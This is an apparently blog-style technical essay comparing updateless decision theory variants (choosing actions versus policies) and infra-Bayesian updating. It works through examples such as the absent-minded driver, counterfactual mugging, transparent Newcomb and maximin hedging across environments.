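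Nesov's remaining objection was that M should be a general algorithm for estimating what follows from a decision. A builder chooses the algorithm but not what it returns in a particular game. The description of Dai's game doesn't imply that the other copy will output B, so a good algorithm should be uncertain about it. Nesov allowed that the algorithm might still know enough to decide between the outputs. On seeing "1", an agent that gives probability q to outputting B on "2" values A at 20 × q and B at 20 × (1 − q). It outputs A if q is above one half, so 51% is enough. On seeing "2", it outputs B if it is similarly confident that it outputs A on "1". Very weak beliefs would solve the game, but the agent needs some reason to lean towards AB rather than BA.

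One possible source is the builder. McAllister elsewhere proposed thinking of a UDT agent as a kind of deontologist, someone who judges acts by a fixed standard rather than by their consequences. The builder chooses in advance a function for scoring acts, and the agent cares only whether its present act gets the top score. A builder who had already found the best policy could give the agent an M that reproduces it. The agent would then need only UDT1.0, but someone would already have had to compare policies.

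### Following the best policy and finding it

Taylor's 2016 paper *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves that every globally optimal policy is locally optimal, assuming that the expected number of steps is finite from every state under every policy. This is a more general version of the claim that correct beliefs never lead an agent away from the best policy. Taylor's condition for local optimality scores each action a by summing F(s) × Q(s, a) over the states the agent might be in, where F(s) is the expected number of visits to state s and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there. Taylor doesn't scale the weights F(s) to add up to one, so the condition makes sense even for an observation that the agent never makes under its policy. F(s) is then zero in every relevant state, so all actions score zero and the condition allows any of them.

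The absent-minded driver, one of the problems that Taylor lists as fitting her framework, makes a simple test. A driver will pass two exits that look the same, and at the second won't remember having passed the first. In the standard version, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who continues with probability p at any exit gets, on average,

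4 × p × (1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest when the driver continues with probability p = 2/3. Under that policy, the driver reaches the first exit once and the second 2/3 of the time. Weighting each exit by how often the driver reaches it, leaving scores 1 × 0 + 2/3 × 4 = 8/3. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit (a 1/3 chance of 4 and a 2/3 chance of 1) and 1 at the second, so it scores 1 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 8/3. Since the scores are equal, the driver has no reason to depart from the policy. With p = 1/2, continuing would score 3 and leaving only 2, so the driver would have a reason to depart from it. According to a commenter on Taylor's post, the 1997 paper by Piccione and Rubinstein that introduced the driver already contained this result.

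In this problem, 2/3 is the only value of p that passes Taylor's condition, so an agent could use the condition to find the best policy as well as to check it. With several observations, an agent often can't find the best policy this way. An agent that always outputs A in the $100 and $200 game calculates F and Q correctly for its actual policy, and given those values, it keeps outputting A. Correct beliefs about its own policy don't help an agent choose between policies when adopting any of them would make the corresponding beliefs true.

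Neither Taylor's condition nor Oesterheld's variant is quite UDT1.0, because both hold the agent's responses to other observations fixed. Another commenter pointed out that Oesterheld's formula also discards courses of events that never include the present observation. The commenter thought the formula would be close to UDT1.0 if it kept those courses of events and let the agent hold more realistic beliefs about its other responses, given its action. In the formula above, r could then vary with a. This would help an agent in the $100 and $200 game if it believed that outputting B on "1" made it much more likely to output B on "2", though it would again need a reason for this belief.

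Demski and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to prove that a UDT1.0 agent can trust itself. By their definition, one moment of an agent trusts another if the first does not prefer to modify the second. They prove that a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy of modifying itself, assuming only that the payoff depends on the agent's effective behaviour. For UDT1.0, they also assume Policy Coordination, which means that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must judge each action in that policy to be at least as good as its own action at the same observation.

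Assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good excludes the agent that always outputs A. That agent judges B to be worse on each input, even though "always B" is a better policy overall. Under this assumption, a UDT1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with their theorem, because the agent's trust in its decisions comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" rather than from how it decides.

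Policy Coordination is also a stronger assumption than an agent needs to play well. Suppose an agent in Dai's game is nearly certain that it outputs A on "1" and B on "2". The reverse mapping is equally good overall, but the agent expects to output B on "2", so it judges outputting B on "1" to be almost worthless. The assumption therefore fails for this agent, even though it gets the full $20.

### Several agents, or several decisions?

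If UDT1.0 can get stuck only in unusual problems, a theorist might reasonably ignore the difference between choosing actions and choosing policies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took roughly this position when they presented functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a function that other things may also be computing. They used a version that chooses actions. In footnotes, they said they prefer a version that chooses policies, but that as far as they could tell, the difference matters only in certain multi-agent dilemmas.

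In the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev found it mystifying that functional decision theory had dropped the idea of choosing a map from inputs to outputs. Elsewhere he called the theory a downgrade and said the claim about multi-agent dilemmas was wrong. The first complaint is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed choosing policies and left it out to simplify their exposition, but the objection about multi-agent dilemmas concerns the substance of the theory.

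Soares replied that every case he knew of where an agent needs to choose a policy involves some sort of coordination between agents. He had also come to think that people attribute many results to policy choice that really come from not updating. For example, an agent refuses blackmail because of the effects in the world where nobody blackmails it, even though it can see that it isn't in that world. This is a good argument for UDT1.0. Counterfactual mugging, the letter about the scandal and the virus each contain a single decision, so an agent that keeps its prior can handle them by comparing actions.

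Another participant offered a counterexample with one agent and one predictor. The agent will learn a fact O that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and will then take action 0 or 1. The predictor knows the agent's source code but not O. Let p₀ be the probability that the agent takes action 1 if O is 0, and p₁ the probability that it does so if O is 1. The predictor works out both, and the agent's utility is

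p₀ − 100 × (p₀ − p₁)²

Always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 0 is worth 0. But an agent that expects to take action 0 whether O is 0 or 1 would get −99 if it switched only when O is 0, and −100 if it switched only when O is 1. So it keeps taking action 0, even though there is no other agent to coordinate with.

The agent is stuck only if it can't randomise. If it can, it can raise p₀, the probability of taking action 1 when O is 0, to half a percent, which is worth 0.005 − 0.0025 = 0.0025. It then does better to match that probability when O is 1, and after that to raise p₀ again. Always taking action 1 is the only policy that no such adjustment improves. So this example supports choosing whole policies for agents that can't make small changes to their behaviour, but not for agents that can.

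Soares accepted that it was incorrect to say choosing a policy "only matters in multi-agent dilemmas". He proposed the weaker claim that it matters only in problems that can be transformed into multi-agent problems where the agents have to coordinate, in the logical sense, before they make their observations. Under this claim, Transparent Newcomb would not be such a problem, because each instance of the agent can "wing it" once it sees the boxes.

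The discussion also produced three versions of one problem that show how little the number of agents matters. In the first, two people wake, one in a red room and one in a blue room, and both get $100 if they press different buttons. In the second, one person wakes in the two rooms on consecutive days, with no memory of the day before, and gets $100 for pressing different buttons. In the third, one person wakes once, in one room, and gets $100 if a predictor forecasts that they would have pressed the other button in the other room. The same ways of assigning buttons to colours earn the $100 in all three versions.

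### Counterfactual mugging with a closed box

A constructed example, meant only as an illustration, brings the issue closer to the original mugging. On tails, Omega still asks for $10. On heads, Omega puts $100 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails, and otherwise leaves the box empty. The agent then either opens the box and keeps what is inside, or takes a sure $60 instead. Its expected winnings in advance are:

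| | Open the box on heads | Take the $60 on heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $45 | $25 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $30 |

The best policy is to pay on tails and open the box on heads. If the agent changed only its response to tails, it would get nothing on average, and if it changed only its response to heads, it would get $25. Refusing on tails and taking the $60 on heads is also a local optimum. It yields $30 on average, and changing only the response to tails lowers that to $25, while changing only the response to heads lowers it to nothing. An agent that correctly expects to take the $60 has no reason to pay on tails, and an agent that correctly expects to refuse has no reason to open an empty box. An agent can therefore be updateless and predict its own behaviour correctly, yet get $15 less on average than it would with the best policy.

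Suppose the agent isn't sure what it would do if the coin landed the other way. If it sees tails and gives probability q to opening the box on heads, paying is worth 25 + 20q and refusing is worth 30 − 30q, so it pays whenever q is above 0.1. If it sees heads and gives probability r to paying on tails, opening the box is worth 45r and taking the money is worth 30 − 5r, so it opens the box only if r is above 0.6. An agent that starts with q and r both at 0.5 would therefore pay on tails but take the $60 on heads. That combination is worth $25, less than either local optimum.

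A more reflective agent might use its conclusion about one response to revise its expectation about the other, but the result then depends on which response it considers first. If it considers tails first, it concludes that it pays, so the box is full and the agent should open it. If it considers heads first, it concludes that it takes the $60, so it has no reason to pay. UDT1.0 doesn't specify an order, and choosing the right one in this example requires looking at the whole table.

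The closed box is harder than the original mugging because the agent has a second decision to make. Omega's presence doesn't explain the difference, since Omega is also in the original mugging, where choosing an action is enough. Omega could be counted as a second agent, which would make this a multi-agent problem, but it follows a fixed rule and has no preferences to satisfy, so the agent doesn't have to coordinate with it.

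If Omega makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent, then on heads the world contains both the copy, which decides whether to pay, and the real agent, which decides whether to open the box. They could count as two agents. But Omega might instead make its forecast by proving a theorem about the agent's source code or by knowing its habits well, and the payoffs would be the same. It would be odd if the right decision procedure depended on Omega's forecasting method.

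So Yudkowsky and Soares's original claim is false if we count agents in the ordinary way. On Soares's later version, the agent on heads and the agent on tails count as two parties that must coordinate in advance, so the claim covers the closed box. But we can describe any problem this way if the best response to one observation depends on the response to another. Soares's weaker claim is therefore close to the claim that choosing a policy matters when an agent has to coordinate its responses, which a defender of UDT1.1 would accept.

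### Conditioning on an action or on a policy

Evidential decision theory contains a similar-looking split between action-evidential and policy-evidential agents. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an agent that alternates between acting and observing in an environment whose hidden state may influence both what the agent does and what happens to it. At each step, an action-evidential agent assigns a probability to its next observation by conditioning on its history and its next action. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on everything it would do later, up to the end of a fixed lifetime.

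One example involves a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If it doesn't, it may later meet a kitten, which it can choose to pet. Petting is pleasant, but infected agents are more likely to do it, so petting is evidence of infection. In the version that Everitt and colleagues formalise, illness lowers utility by 10, seeing the doctor lowers it by 4, and petting raises it by 1.

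Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agents have the parasite, that half of each group will meet a kitten, and that 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones would pet it. An action-evidential agent deciding about the doctor has no kitten to respond to yet, so it puts the chance of infection at 50%. A policy-evidential agent with a policy of not petting also conditions on never petting a kitten. This is true of 90% of healthy agents and 60% of infected ones, including those that never meet one, so its estimate falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%. Everitt and colleagues report that in their version, the policy-evidential agent finds the doctor unattractive for this reason, while the action-evidential agent prefers to go.

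Everitt and colleagues prove that, in causal decision theory, intervening on the agent's whole future policy gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on its next action. The probabilities match because an intervention sets the later actions without treating them as evidence about the hidden state, and later actions don't cause earlier observations.

Conditioning on a whole policy still differs from choosing one, as UDT1.1 does. Everitt and colleagues require the policy to be time consistent, meaning that its action at each history is the best one given the rest of the policy. They consider whether a policy-evidential agent could make rain less likely by planning a very improbable action in case of rain. The agent usually couldn't, because that action would no longer be the best once it rained, so the plan would not be time consistent.

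Both kinds of evidential agent also update on what they see. In a version of Newcomb's problem where they may look into the opaque box before choosing, each would take both boxes after looking, so they avoid looking. A UDT1.0 agent that looked could still take one box, because it doesn't discard the possibility that its observation rules out. How much of its policy an agent conditions on is therefore separate from whether it updates.

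### Two problems with one solution

In a discussion of updatelessness, one commenter argued that choosing a global policy is an attempt to solve two problems at once. The first is how an agent's instances in different possible environments can coordinate. The second is how an agent can keep caring about counterfactual situations after its observations contradict them. The commenter thought global policies were the wrong approach to the first problem and obscured the nature of the second.

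The commenter compared UDT's approach to coordination to getting cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by using identical agents. Instances of a real agent may have different amounts of computing power or be working on different tasks, so they may not do the same calculation. The commenter thought they would do better to coordinate as unrelated agents would. Another participant objected that nobody had shown that cooperation is possible in such a general case.

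The commenter saw the second problem as one of preserving values. An agent that expects to update can modify itself beforehand so that it still cares about branches it later rules out. But this preserves its concern only for branches that come after the modification. The commenter tentatively proposed giving all instances of the agent one fixed definition of what they value, which would cover situations they know to be unreal, and letting their decision procedures differ. The commenter admitted to being "utterly confused" about how to do this.

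If the two problems are separate, UDT1.0 solves the second but not the first. A UDT1.0 agent pays on tails in the original mugging because it still values the heads branch. It values that branch just as much in the closed-box version, where it may refuse to pay only because it expects to take the $60 on heads.

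## What an update on an observation must remember about the other branches

An ordinary Bayesian agent drops the branches that an observation rules out, which saves a great deal of computation. If an agent could update but keep a small record of those branches, it might save much of that computation and still follow its advance policy. How much the record must contain depends on the problem, and in the simplest case it can be empty.

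### One environment and no predictor

Suppose the agent has reached history h. Its policy π divides into π_h, which covers what it does at h and afterwards, and the off-history policy π_¬h, which covers everything else. The complete histories divide in the same way, into those that pass through h and those that don't. So

expected utility of π = P(h) × V(π_h) + W(π_¬h)

Here P(h) is the prior probability of reaching h, and V is the expected utility given that the agent reaches h. W is the sum, over all the other histories, of each history's utility times its probability.

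If nobody is predicting the agent, W does not vary with π_h. A history that avoids h never uses the agent's response at h or later, so that response does not affect the history's probability or value. P(h) may depend on what the agent did on the way to h, but those actions belong to π_¬h and are now in the past. An agent at h is therefore maximising P(h)·V + W, where P(h) is positive and both P(h) and W are fixed. Neither can change which continuation is best, so the agent can forget both.

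Much the same holds if the agent is unsure which environment it is in. Give environment i a prior weight w_i, and let P_i, V_i and W_i be its versions of the three quantities. Then

expected utility of π = the sum, over all i, of w_i × P_i(h) × V_i(π_h), plus the sum, over all i, of w_i × W_i(π_¬h)

The second sum is again fixed. In the first, each environment counts in proportion to w_i × P_i(h), its prior weight times the probability it gave to what the agent saw. Bayes's rule gives these same weights, scaled to add to one. A Bayesian agent can ignore its off-history policy because it adds the environments together, so the contributions from other branches add up to a single constant.

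### When the other branches respond to the present action

A predictor can make W depend on π_h. In counterfactual mugging, for example, paying on tails adds $50 to W, but an agent that conditions on tails leaves out that $50.

P(h) can also depend on what the agent does at h. Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor (2024), separates the two cases in *UDT1.01*, a series of posts on adapting updateless decision theory for agents with limited computing power. A decision has an "acausal" effect when it changes what happens in a branch the agent is not in, as in the mugging, and a "retrocausal" effect when it changes what has already happened in the agent's own past, because something foresaw the decision.

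Parfit's hitchhiker is a standard example of the second kind. The agent is stranded in a desert, and a driver who reads people well will take it to town only if he predicts that it will pay him $10,000 once there. Suppose the agent values its life at $1 million and the driver is right 999 times in 1,000. In advance, a policy of paying is worth 0.999 × $990,000, or about $989,000, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. Once in town, the agent gains $10,000 by refusing. An agent that conditions on being in town sets P(h), the probability of getting there, to 1, and so ignores the reason for paying, which was that it raised P(h).

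An updating agent could handle both examples if it remembered, for each action it might now take, the probability of having reached this point and the value of the branches that lead elsewhere. These are only a few numbers, and neither example requires an off-history policy because the agent has no other decision to make. But if the agent does have another decision, W may depend on both decisions together. In the closed-box version of the mugging, paying on tails adds $50 to W if the agent would open the box on heads, and nothing if it would take the sure $60 instead.

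### Judging by the worst case

What a policy does in branches that don't occur can matter even if nobody predicts anything, when the agent considers several environments possible but has no probabilities for them (Knightian uncertainty). The agent can't average over the environments, so under infra-Bayesianism it chooses the policy with the best worst case (maximin).

On the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy explained why an agent might want to reason like this. The world is usually too complicated for the agent to describe exactly, but it may have a simple property the agent can exploit. For example, an agent receiving an endless string of bits might suspect that every even-numbered bit is 0 and have no idea about the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian has to spread probability over particular ways of filling in the odd bits, and every way it can compute may be wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can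 instead be the set of all distributions in which the even bits are 0. The hypothesis doesn't say how likely each distribution in the set is, so the agent can be sure only of its lowest expected utility across the set.

Here is an example constructed for illustration. The agent sees L or R, each with probability 1/2 in both of two environments. After L it chooses p or q, and after R it chooses x or y. The payoffs are:

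| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p after L | 0 | 10 |
| q after L | 10 | 0 |
| x after R | 6 | 0 |
| y after R | 2 | 3 |

Averaging over L and R gives the expected payoff of each complete policy:

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| p after L, x after R | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| p after L, y after R | 1 | 6.5 | 1 |
| q after L, x after R | 8 | 0 | 0 |
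| q after L, y after R | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose the agent sees R. If it would have chosen p after L, x is better, because the worst case is 3 with x and 1 with y. If it would have chosen q after L, y is better, because the worst case is 1.5 with y and 0 with x. The agent therefore can't tell which action is better without knowing what it would have done after L, even though nothing it does after R affects any payoff after L.

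The agent is hedging. Choosing p after L yields 10 in environment 2 and leaves environment 1 as the worse one, where x compensates by yielding 6. Choosing q leaves environment 2 as the worse one, and only y yields anything there. Each W_i in the earlier formula is still fixed, but the two no longer combine into one constant. The agent adds a different amount to each environment's payoff before taking the lower total, so these amounts can change which environment is worse.

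After R, x yields 6 or 0 and y yields 2 or 3, so an agent that forgets about L chooses y for its worst case of 2. If its policy was to choose p after L, choosing y lowers the whole policy's guaranteed payoff from 3 to 1. But a Bayesian who thinks the environments equally likely values x at 3 and y at 2.5 after R, so it chooses x whatever it would have done after L.

These figures assume that the agent can't randomise. If it could choose p 80% of the time after L and x after R, it would get 4 in either environment. After R it would still need to know about L, because with that mixture x guarantees 4 and y guarantees only 2. Infra-Bayesianism in its original form uses deterministic policies, partly because a randomising agent assumes it has a source of random bits that nothing else in the world can read.

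Diffractor and Vanessa make the same point with a fair coin in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The agent sees the coin and says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best policy is always to say "tails", which is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS.

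When the coin lands heads, an agent that looks only at this branch is indifferent, because each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. An agent that remembers it would have said "tails" on tails adds 0.5 for that branch in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. For this agent, saying "heads" guarantees only 0.25, while saying "tails" guarantees 0.5. If it had mistakenly committed to saying "heads" on tails, the tails branch would add nothing in COPY, and "heads" would be the better word now.

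One reader doubted that the earlier self is right and the indifferent later self is wrong. To strengthen the objection, the reader changed REVERSE HEADS so that saying "heads" on heads earns 0.1 instead of 0. After seeing heads, the agent is then certain to get 0.1 by saying "heads" and nothing by saying "tails", but the policy chosen in advance is still to say "tails".

One reply was that the same doubt applies to Bayesian updating, since nothing forces an agent to derive its present beliefs from its past ones by Bayes's rule. The question for both theories is how to update so that the earlier self's verdict stands. I think this reply is right within updateless decision theory, which already accepts the earlier self's verdict in the mugging. But the reply gives no reason to accept maximin, and someone who rejects updatelessness can reasonably side with the later self.

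### The infra-Bayesian update

The obvious way to update a set of probability distributions is to condition each one separately. According to *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021), this loses information about how well each environment predicted the observation and about what the agent could expect in the branches that didn't happen.

Restoring only the first kind would make matters worse. In an invented example, an observation has probability 50% in environment 1 and 1% in environment 2. The agent can then take action s, worth 1 in environment 1 and 0.4 in environment 2, or action t, worth 0.2 in environment 1 and 0.5 in environment 2. Multiplying each value by the probability of the observation gives 0.5 and 0.004 for s, and 0.1 and 0.005 for t. An agent that compares worst cases therefore chooses t, even though the observation was very unlikely in environment 2. Scaling down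 the values in environment 2 makes it look like the worst environment for both actions, so it alone determines the choice.

Suppose the agent's policy earns 0.6 in either environment if it doesn't make the observation. The missing branches then contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 in environment 1 and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 in environment 2. With these added, s is worth 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.598 in environment 2, while t is worth 0.4 and 0.599. Now s has the better worst case, 0.598 against 0.4. Environment 2 looked much worse than it was because most of its value comes from the branches where the agent sees something else.

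Kosoy and Appel therefore replace each probability distribution with a pair (m, b). The first part, m, is a measure, which assigns weights to histories as a probability distribution does, except that the weights need not add up to one. The second part, b, is a constant amount of utility. The value of a pair is the utility of each history times its weight, added up, plus b. A hypothesis supplies a set of pairs for each policy, and the agent judges the policy by the lowest value in its set. (The full theory also allows negative weights, which simplify some of the proofs.)

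When the agent reaches h, it keeps the off-history policy π_¬h fixed and considers different continuations. For each continuation, it takes the pairs for the complete policy and changes them as follows:

new measure = m_h / N

new constant = (b + m_off − F) / N

The terms are:

- m_h is the part of m that lies on histories passing through h, with h itself cut off the front. The agent does not scale it back up to one at this stage, so it still records how probable h was.
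- m_off is the expected utility that m gives to the histories that avoid h. The agent moves this into the constant, together with any b it already had.
- F is a floor: the lowest total the hypothesis allows under π_¬h if everything after h is worth 0.
- N is the rescaling term. It is the highest guarantee the agent could have if everything after h were worth 1, minus F.

Subtracting F and dividing by N puts the updated values on a scale where the worst guarantee is 0 and the best is 1. F and N are the same for every pair, so they don't affect the choice. The information about other branches is in m_off. (When a hypothesis includes infinite rewards, as it does in the theory's treatment of predictors, the definition also removes pairs that give any weight to infinite reward outside h.)

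To apply this update to the L and R example, we divide the payoffs by ten so that they lie between 0 and 1. If the agent's policy after L is p, then m_off is 0 in environment 1 and 0.5 in environment 2, and the floor is 0. If everything after R were worth 1, the totals would be 0.5 and 1, so N is 0.5. After the update, each environment has a measure of total weight 1, and the constants are 0 and 1. Action x is now worth 0.6 in environment 1 and 0 + 1 = 1 in environment 2, so it guarantees 0.6. Action y is worth 0.2 and 1.3, so it guarantees only 0.2, and the agent chooses x. If the agent's policy after L had been q, the constants would be 1 and 0. Then x would guarantee 0 and y would guarantee 0.3, so the agent would choose y.

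N has the same role as the probability of the observation in Bayes's rule, and it equals that probability if there is only one environment. With more than one, it need not behave like a probability. For s and t, the floor is 0.3 and the guarantee with everything after the observation worth 1 is 0.604, so N is 0.304, while the observation has probability 0.5 in one environment and 0.01 in the other. For the opposite observation, with the agent committed to s in the first branch, N is 0.99, so the two values of N add up to well over 1.

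In the AXRP interview, Kosoy pointed out that this update depends on the agent's utility function and on its policy in the counterfactual branches. Bayes's rule requires neither. Unlike two Bayesians, two infra-Bayesians with the same prior who see the same thing may end up with different beliefs if they want different things, because the constants are amounts of utility. An infra-Bayesian whose utility function changed would have to recalculate the constants.

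Updating on h and then on a further stretch of history gives the same result as updating once on the combined history, provided the agent uses the matching off-history policy each time. The agent can therefore keep a running total for each environment and add to it as more branches close, rather than starting again after each observation.

An agent with a prior over several hypotheses updates each one separately and multiplies its weight by that hypothesis's N. A hypothesis on which nothing after h can improve the guarantee has an N of zero and gets no weight, so a hypothesis of certain doom doesn't stop the agent from acting on the others.

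Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993, expressed as preferences over actions, without the pairs. The infra-Bayesian researchers themselves say their main new contribution was to combine this kind of uncertainty with the theory of agents that learn by acting.

### Dynamic consistency and its limits

Kosoy and Appel prove that this update is dynamically consistent, meaning that an agent using it never disagrees with its earlier self about what to do after h. If two policies share the off-history policy π_¬h and differ only in their continuations, then comparing the continuations' values after the update gives the same result (higher, lower or equal) as comparing the policies' values at the start.

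It follows from another of their results, which takes a familiar form:

value of the whole policy at the start = F + N × value of its continuation after the update

In the L and R example, x is worth 0.6 after the update, and 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or 3 on the original scale. For an ordinary environment, the multiplier was P(h) and the added constant was W. Here the agent at h also maximises a quantity that is multiplied by one fixed number and added to another, but only because it has first moved the utility from the other branches into those constants.

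The theorem requires the agent to update with the off-history policy it actually has and the utility function it had at the start. The policy must also be able to produce h, and N must be above zero because the agent divides by it. Suppose we added a third environment to the example, in which R never occurs and the agent always gets nothing. The guarantee would then be zero whatever happened after R, so the update would fail, and the earlier self would have no preference among continuations.

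The hypothesis must also satisfy several conditions, most of them technical. One is that changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect on what happens now. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, this condition allows Omega to fill the box if it predicts that the agent will take only one box for the next 100 rounds. It excludes an Omega who fills the box only if the agent will take only one box forever, because taking both boxes once, a million rounds later, would then affect whether the box is filled now.

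The theorem also covers policy-dependent environments that meet these conditions. The agent looks up the set of pairs for its whole policy, including both the off-history part and the continuation, so the constants may differ between continuations. In counterfactual mugging, the pair for paying includes the $100 from the heads branch, while the pair for refusing includes nothing from that branch, so the agent still pays after updating on tails. Kosoy calls the mugging "exactly the perfect example" of what goes wrong without the constant.

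But dynamic consistency doesn't guarantee a good policy. It only requires each continuation to be best with the off-history policy held fixed, and the off-history policy may itself be bad. In the L and R example, suppose an agent's policy is q after L and y after R. If it sees R, it updates correctly, with q fixed in the L branch, and confirms y. If it sees L, it updates with y fixed in the R branch and confirms q. The agent is consistent, but its policy guarantees only 1.5 when another would guarantee 3. This is the kind of local optimum that can trap UDT1.0, and here it arises without a predictor or copies. To escape it, the agent has to compare pairs of responses, as UDT1.1 does.

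The off-history policy can include past mistakes. Daniel Filan, interviewing Kosoy on AXRP, asked what someone should do if they adopt infra-Bayesianism in middle age after years of reasoning differently. Kosoy tentatively answered that they should choose the policy that is best from the original standpoint, treating what they have already done as a constraint. The update does this automatically because it takes the off-history policy as given, whether or not an infra-Bayesian would have chosen it.

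As adamShimi puts it, the benefit of updating is that the agent can compute its decisions as it goes along and still keep the commitments it would ideally have made at the start. But it can't put off all of the computation. An agent that has settled on doing p after L can wait until it sees R to work out that x is better, but to choose between p and q it needs some idea of what it would do after R.

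### How small the record can be

Kosoy and Appel require the agent to know its entire off-history policy in order to define a theoretical gold standard, which they say real agents don't meet. adamShimi adds that the update doesn't specify how the agent should compute its off-history utility.

The update formula suggests that the agent could remember less than its whole off-history policy. If the environments don't depend on the policy, the off-history policy affects the choice at h only through the probability of h and the value of the other branches in each environment. The agent could store just these numbers, because any two off-history policies that agree on them lead to the same choice.

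An update may not need to remember everything the other branches contribute. In the L and R example, let c₁ and c₂ be what the L branch contributes in environments 1 and 2. Then x guarantees the lower of c₁ + 3 and c₂, and y guarantees the lower of c₁ + 1 and c₂ + 1.5, so x is better exactly when c₂ − c₁ is more than 1. That difference is +5 with p and −5 with q. An agent that sees R therefore only needs to know whether the difference is more than 1, and a rough estimate would be enough to tell.

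The size of this record grows with the number of environments, not with the number of situations the agent might have faced. Even if the L branch contained a thousand decisions, the agent would only need to remember c₁ and c₂. This helps less when the hypothesis contains infinitely many environments, as the one about even-numbered bits does. The agent could then ignore environments that are never the worst case for any continuation it is considering, but it would need a way to identify them. Finding c₁ and c₂ also requires at least an estimate of how well the agent would have done after L.

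An agent must remember more about the other branches when predictors are present, because the value of those branches may change with each action it could take now. There is no general way to shrink this record. *UDT1.01* points out that for any policy, one can describe an environment that gives a good outcome to an agent with exactly that policy and a terrible one to every other agent. In such an environment, a single unknown response in a remote branch can determine whether the present action has any value. Any summary that works must therefore assume something about how strongly, or in how many places, the environment responds to the agent's policy.

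*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, a later post in Diffractor's series, sorts the considerations that bear on an action into four groups. The first three are its causal effects on the future, its retrocausal effects on the past and its acausal effects on other branches. The fourth, which Diffractor had not expected, is a correction for predictable mistakes that the earlier self expects its later self to make by overlooking the power early commitments have of their own.

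Diffractor expresses the last three groups in terms of "influence measures", assuming that such effects are rare and that the agent has a limited budget for acting on them. This is close to what an updating agent would want to keep, which is a record of where its present action makes a difference in other branches, and how much, rather than a list of its responses in all of them. For most decisions the record would be nearly empty, and the agent could reason much like an ordinary Bayesian.

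Such a record could still be wrong where decisions interact. In the closed-box mugging, the influence of paying is either $50 or nothing, depending on what the agent would do with the box, so the accuracy of the recorded figure depends on how well the agent predicts its own behaviour. An agent that starts with the wrong prediction will calculate the wrong influence and may never discover the error, just as the agent with q and y never finds a reason to change either response.

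That expectation may also be hard to obtain. Diffractor distinguishes plannable observations, for which an agent could decide its response ahead of time, from unplanned ones, for which it can't or didn't. If a branch begins with an unplanned observation, the agent has no stored response to consult and can only estimate how that branch would have gone. Whether a rough estimate is enough depends on how close in value its current options are.

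## Whether behaviour in situations that never arise can matter

The live virus example is awkward for people who think that only reachable behaviour matters, and that the rest of a policy can be left blank. An agent that would refuse to pay never has to refuse, yet its disposition to refuse seems to save it $100 million. People who hold this view have to explain that saving, but their case is stronger than the example suggests.

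An agent influences the world through its actions. Two policies can prescribe the same actions throughout a course of events and differ only in situations that don't arise in it. The agent's actions during those events then don't reveal which policy it has. So if the events could happen to an agent with the first policy, it is natural to think they could also happen to an agent with the second. A predictor might treat the two agents differently, but if it mistook one for the other, nothing would ever expose the mistake.

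### The pseudocausality condition

Kosoy and Appel express this idea as a condition that some infra-Bayesian hypotheses meet and others don't. Write Θ(π) for the set of probability distributions over complete histories that a hypothesis allows when the agent's policy is π. The hypothesis is pseudocausal if the following holds for all policies π and π′ and every distribution μ:

if μ is in Θ(π), and π′ fits every history that has positive probability under μ, then μ is in Θ(π′)

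In words, if an outcome distribution is possible under one policy and fits a second, it is possible under the second too. Two policies that both fit μ can differ only at histories to which μ gives probability zero, so changing the agent's behaviour at those histories cannot make μ impossible. (The full condition also covers the constants that an infra-Bayesian agent keeps for branches it has left behind.)

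An ordinary environment meets the condition because it responds only to actions. Any set of ordinary environments also meets it, but an acausal hypothesis may not. Appel later explained that in an acausal hypothesis, the state of the world includes the agent's policy, which other things in the world can read. In a pseudocausal hypothesis, the state need only include the sequence of actions and observations that will happen, which Appel calls a destiny. The agent then exerts its influence by acting in ways inconsistent with bad destinies.

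### Transparent Newcomb

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into a box that holds $100 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Otherwise the box is empty. A second box always holds $1. The agent can "one-box" by taking only the first box, or "two-box" by taking both. It has four policies, shown here with their average winnings for a perfect predictor and for one that leaves the box in the wrong state 1% of the time:

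| If full | If empty | Perfect predictor | 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $100 | $99.00 |
| One-box | Two-box | $100 | $99.01 |
| Two-box | One-box | $0 | $1.01 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1 | $2.00 |

With a perfect predictor, an agent that always two-boxes finds the first box empty, takes both and gets $1. The history "empty, two-box" also fits the policy of one-boxing if the box is full and two-boxing if it is empty. A pseudocausal hypothesis would therefore allow this history under that policy. But the predictor always fills the box for an agent with that policy, and the agent gets $100, so an accurate hypothesis about the game cannot be pseudocausal.

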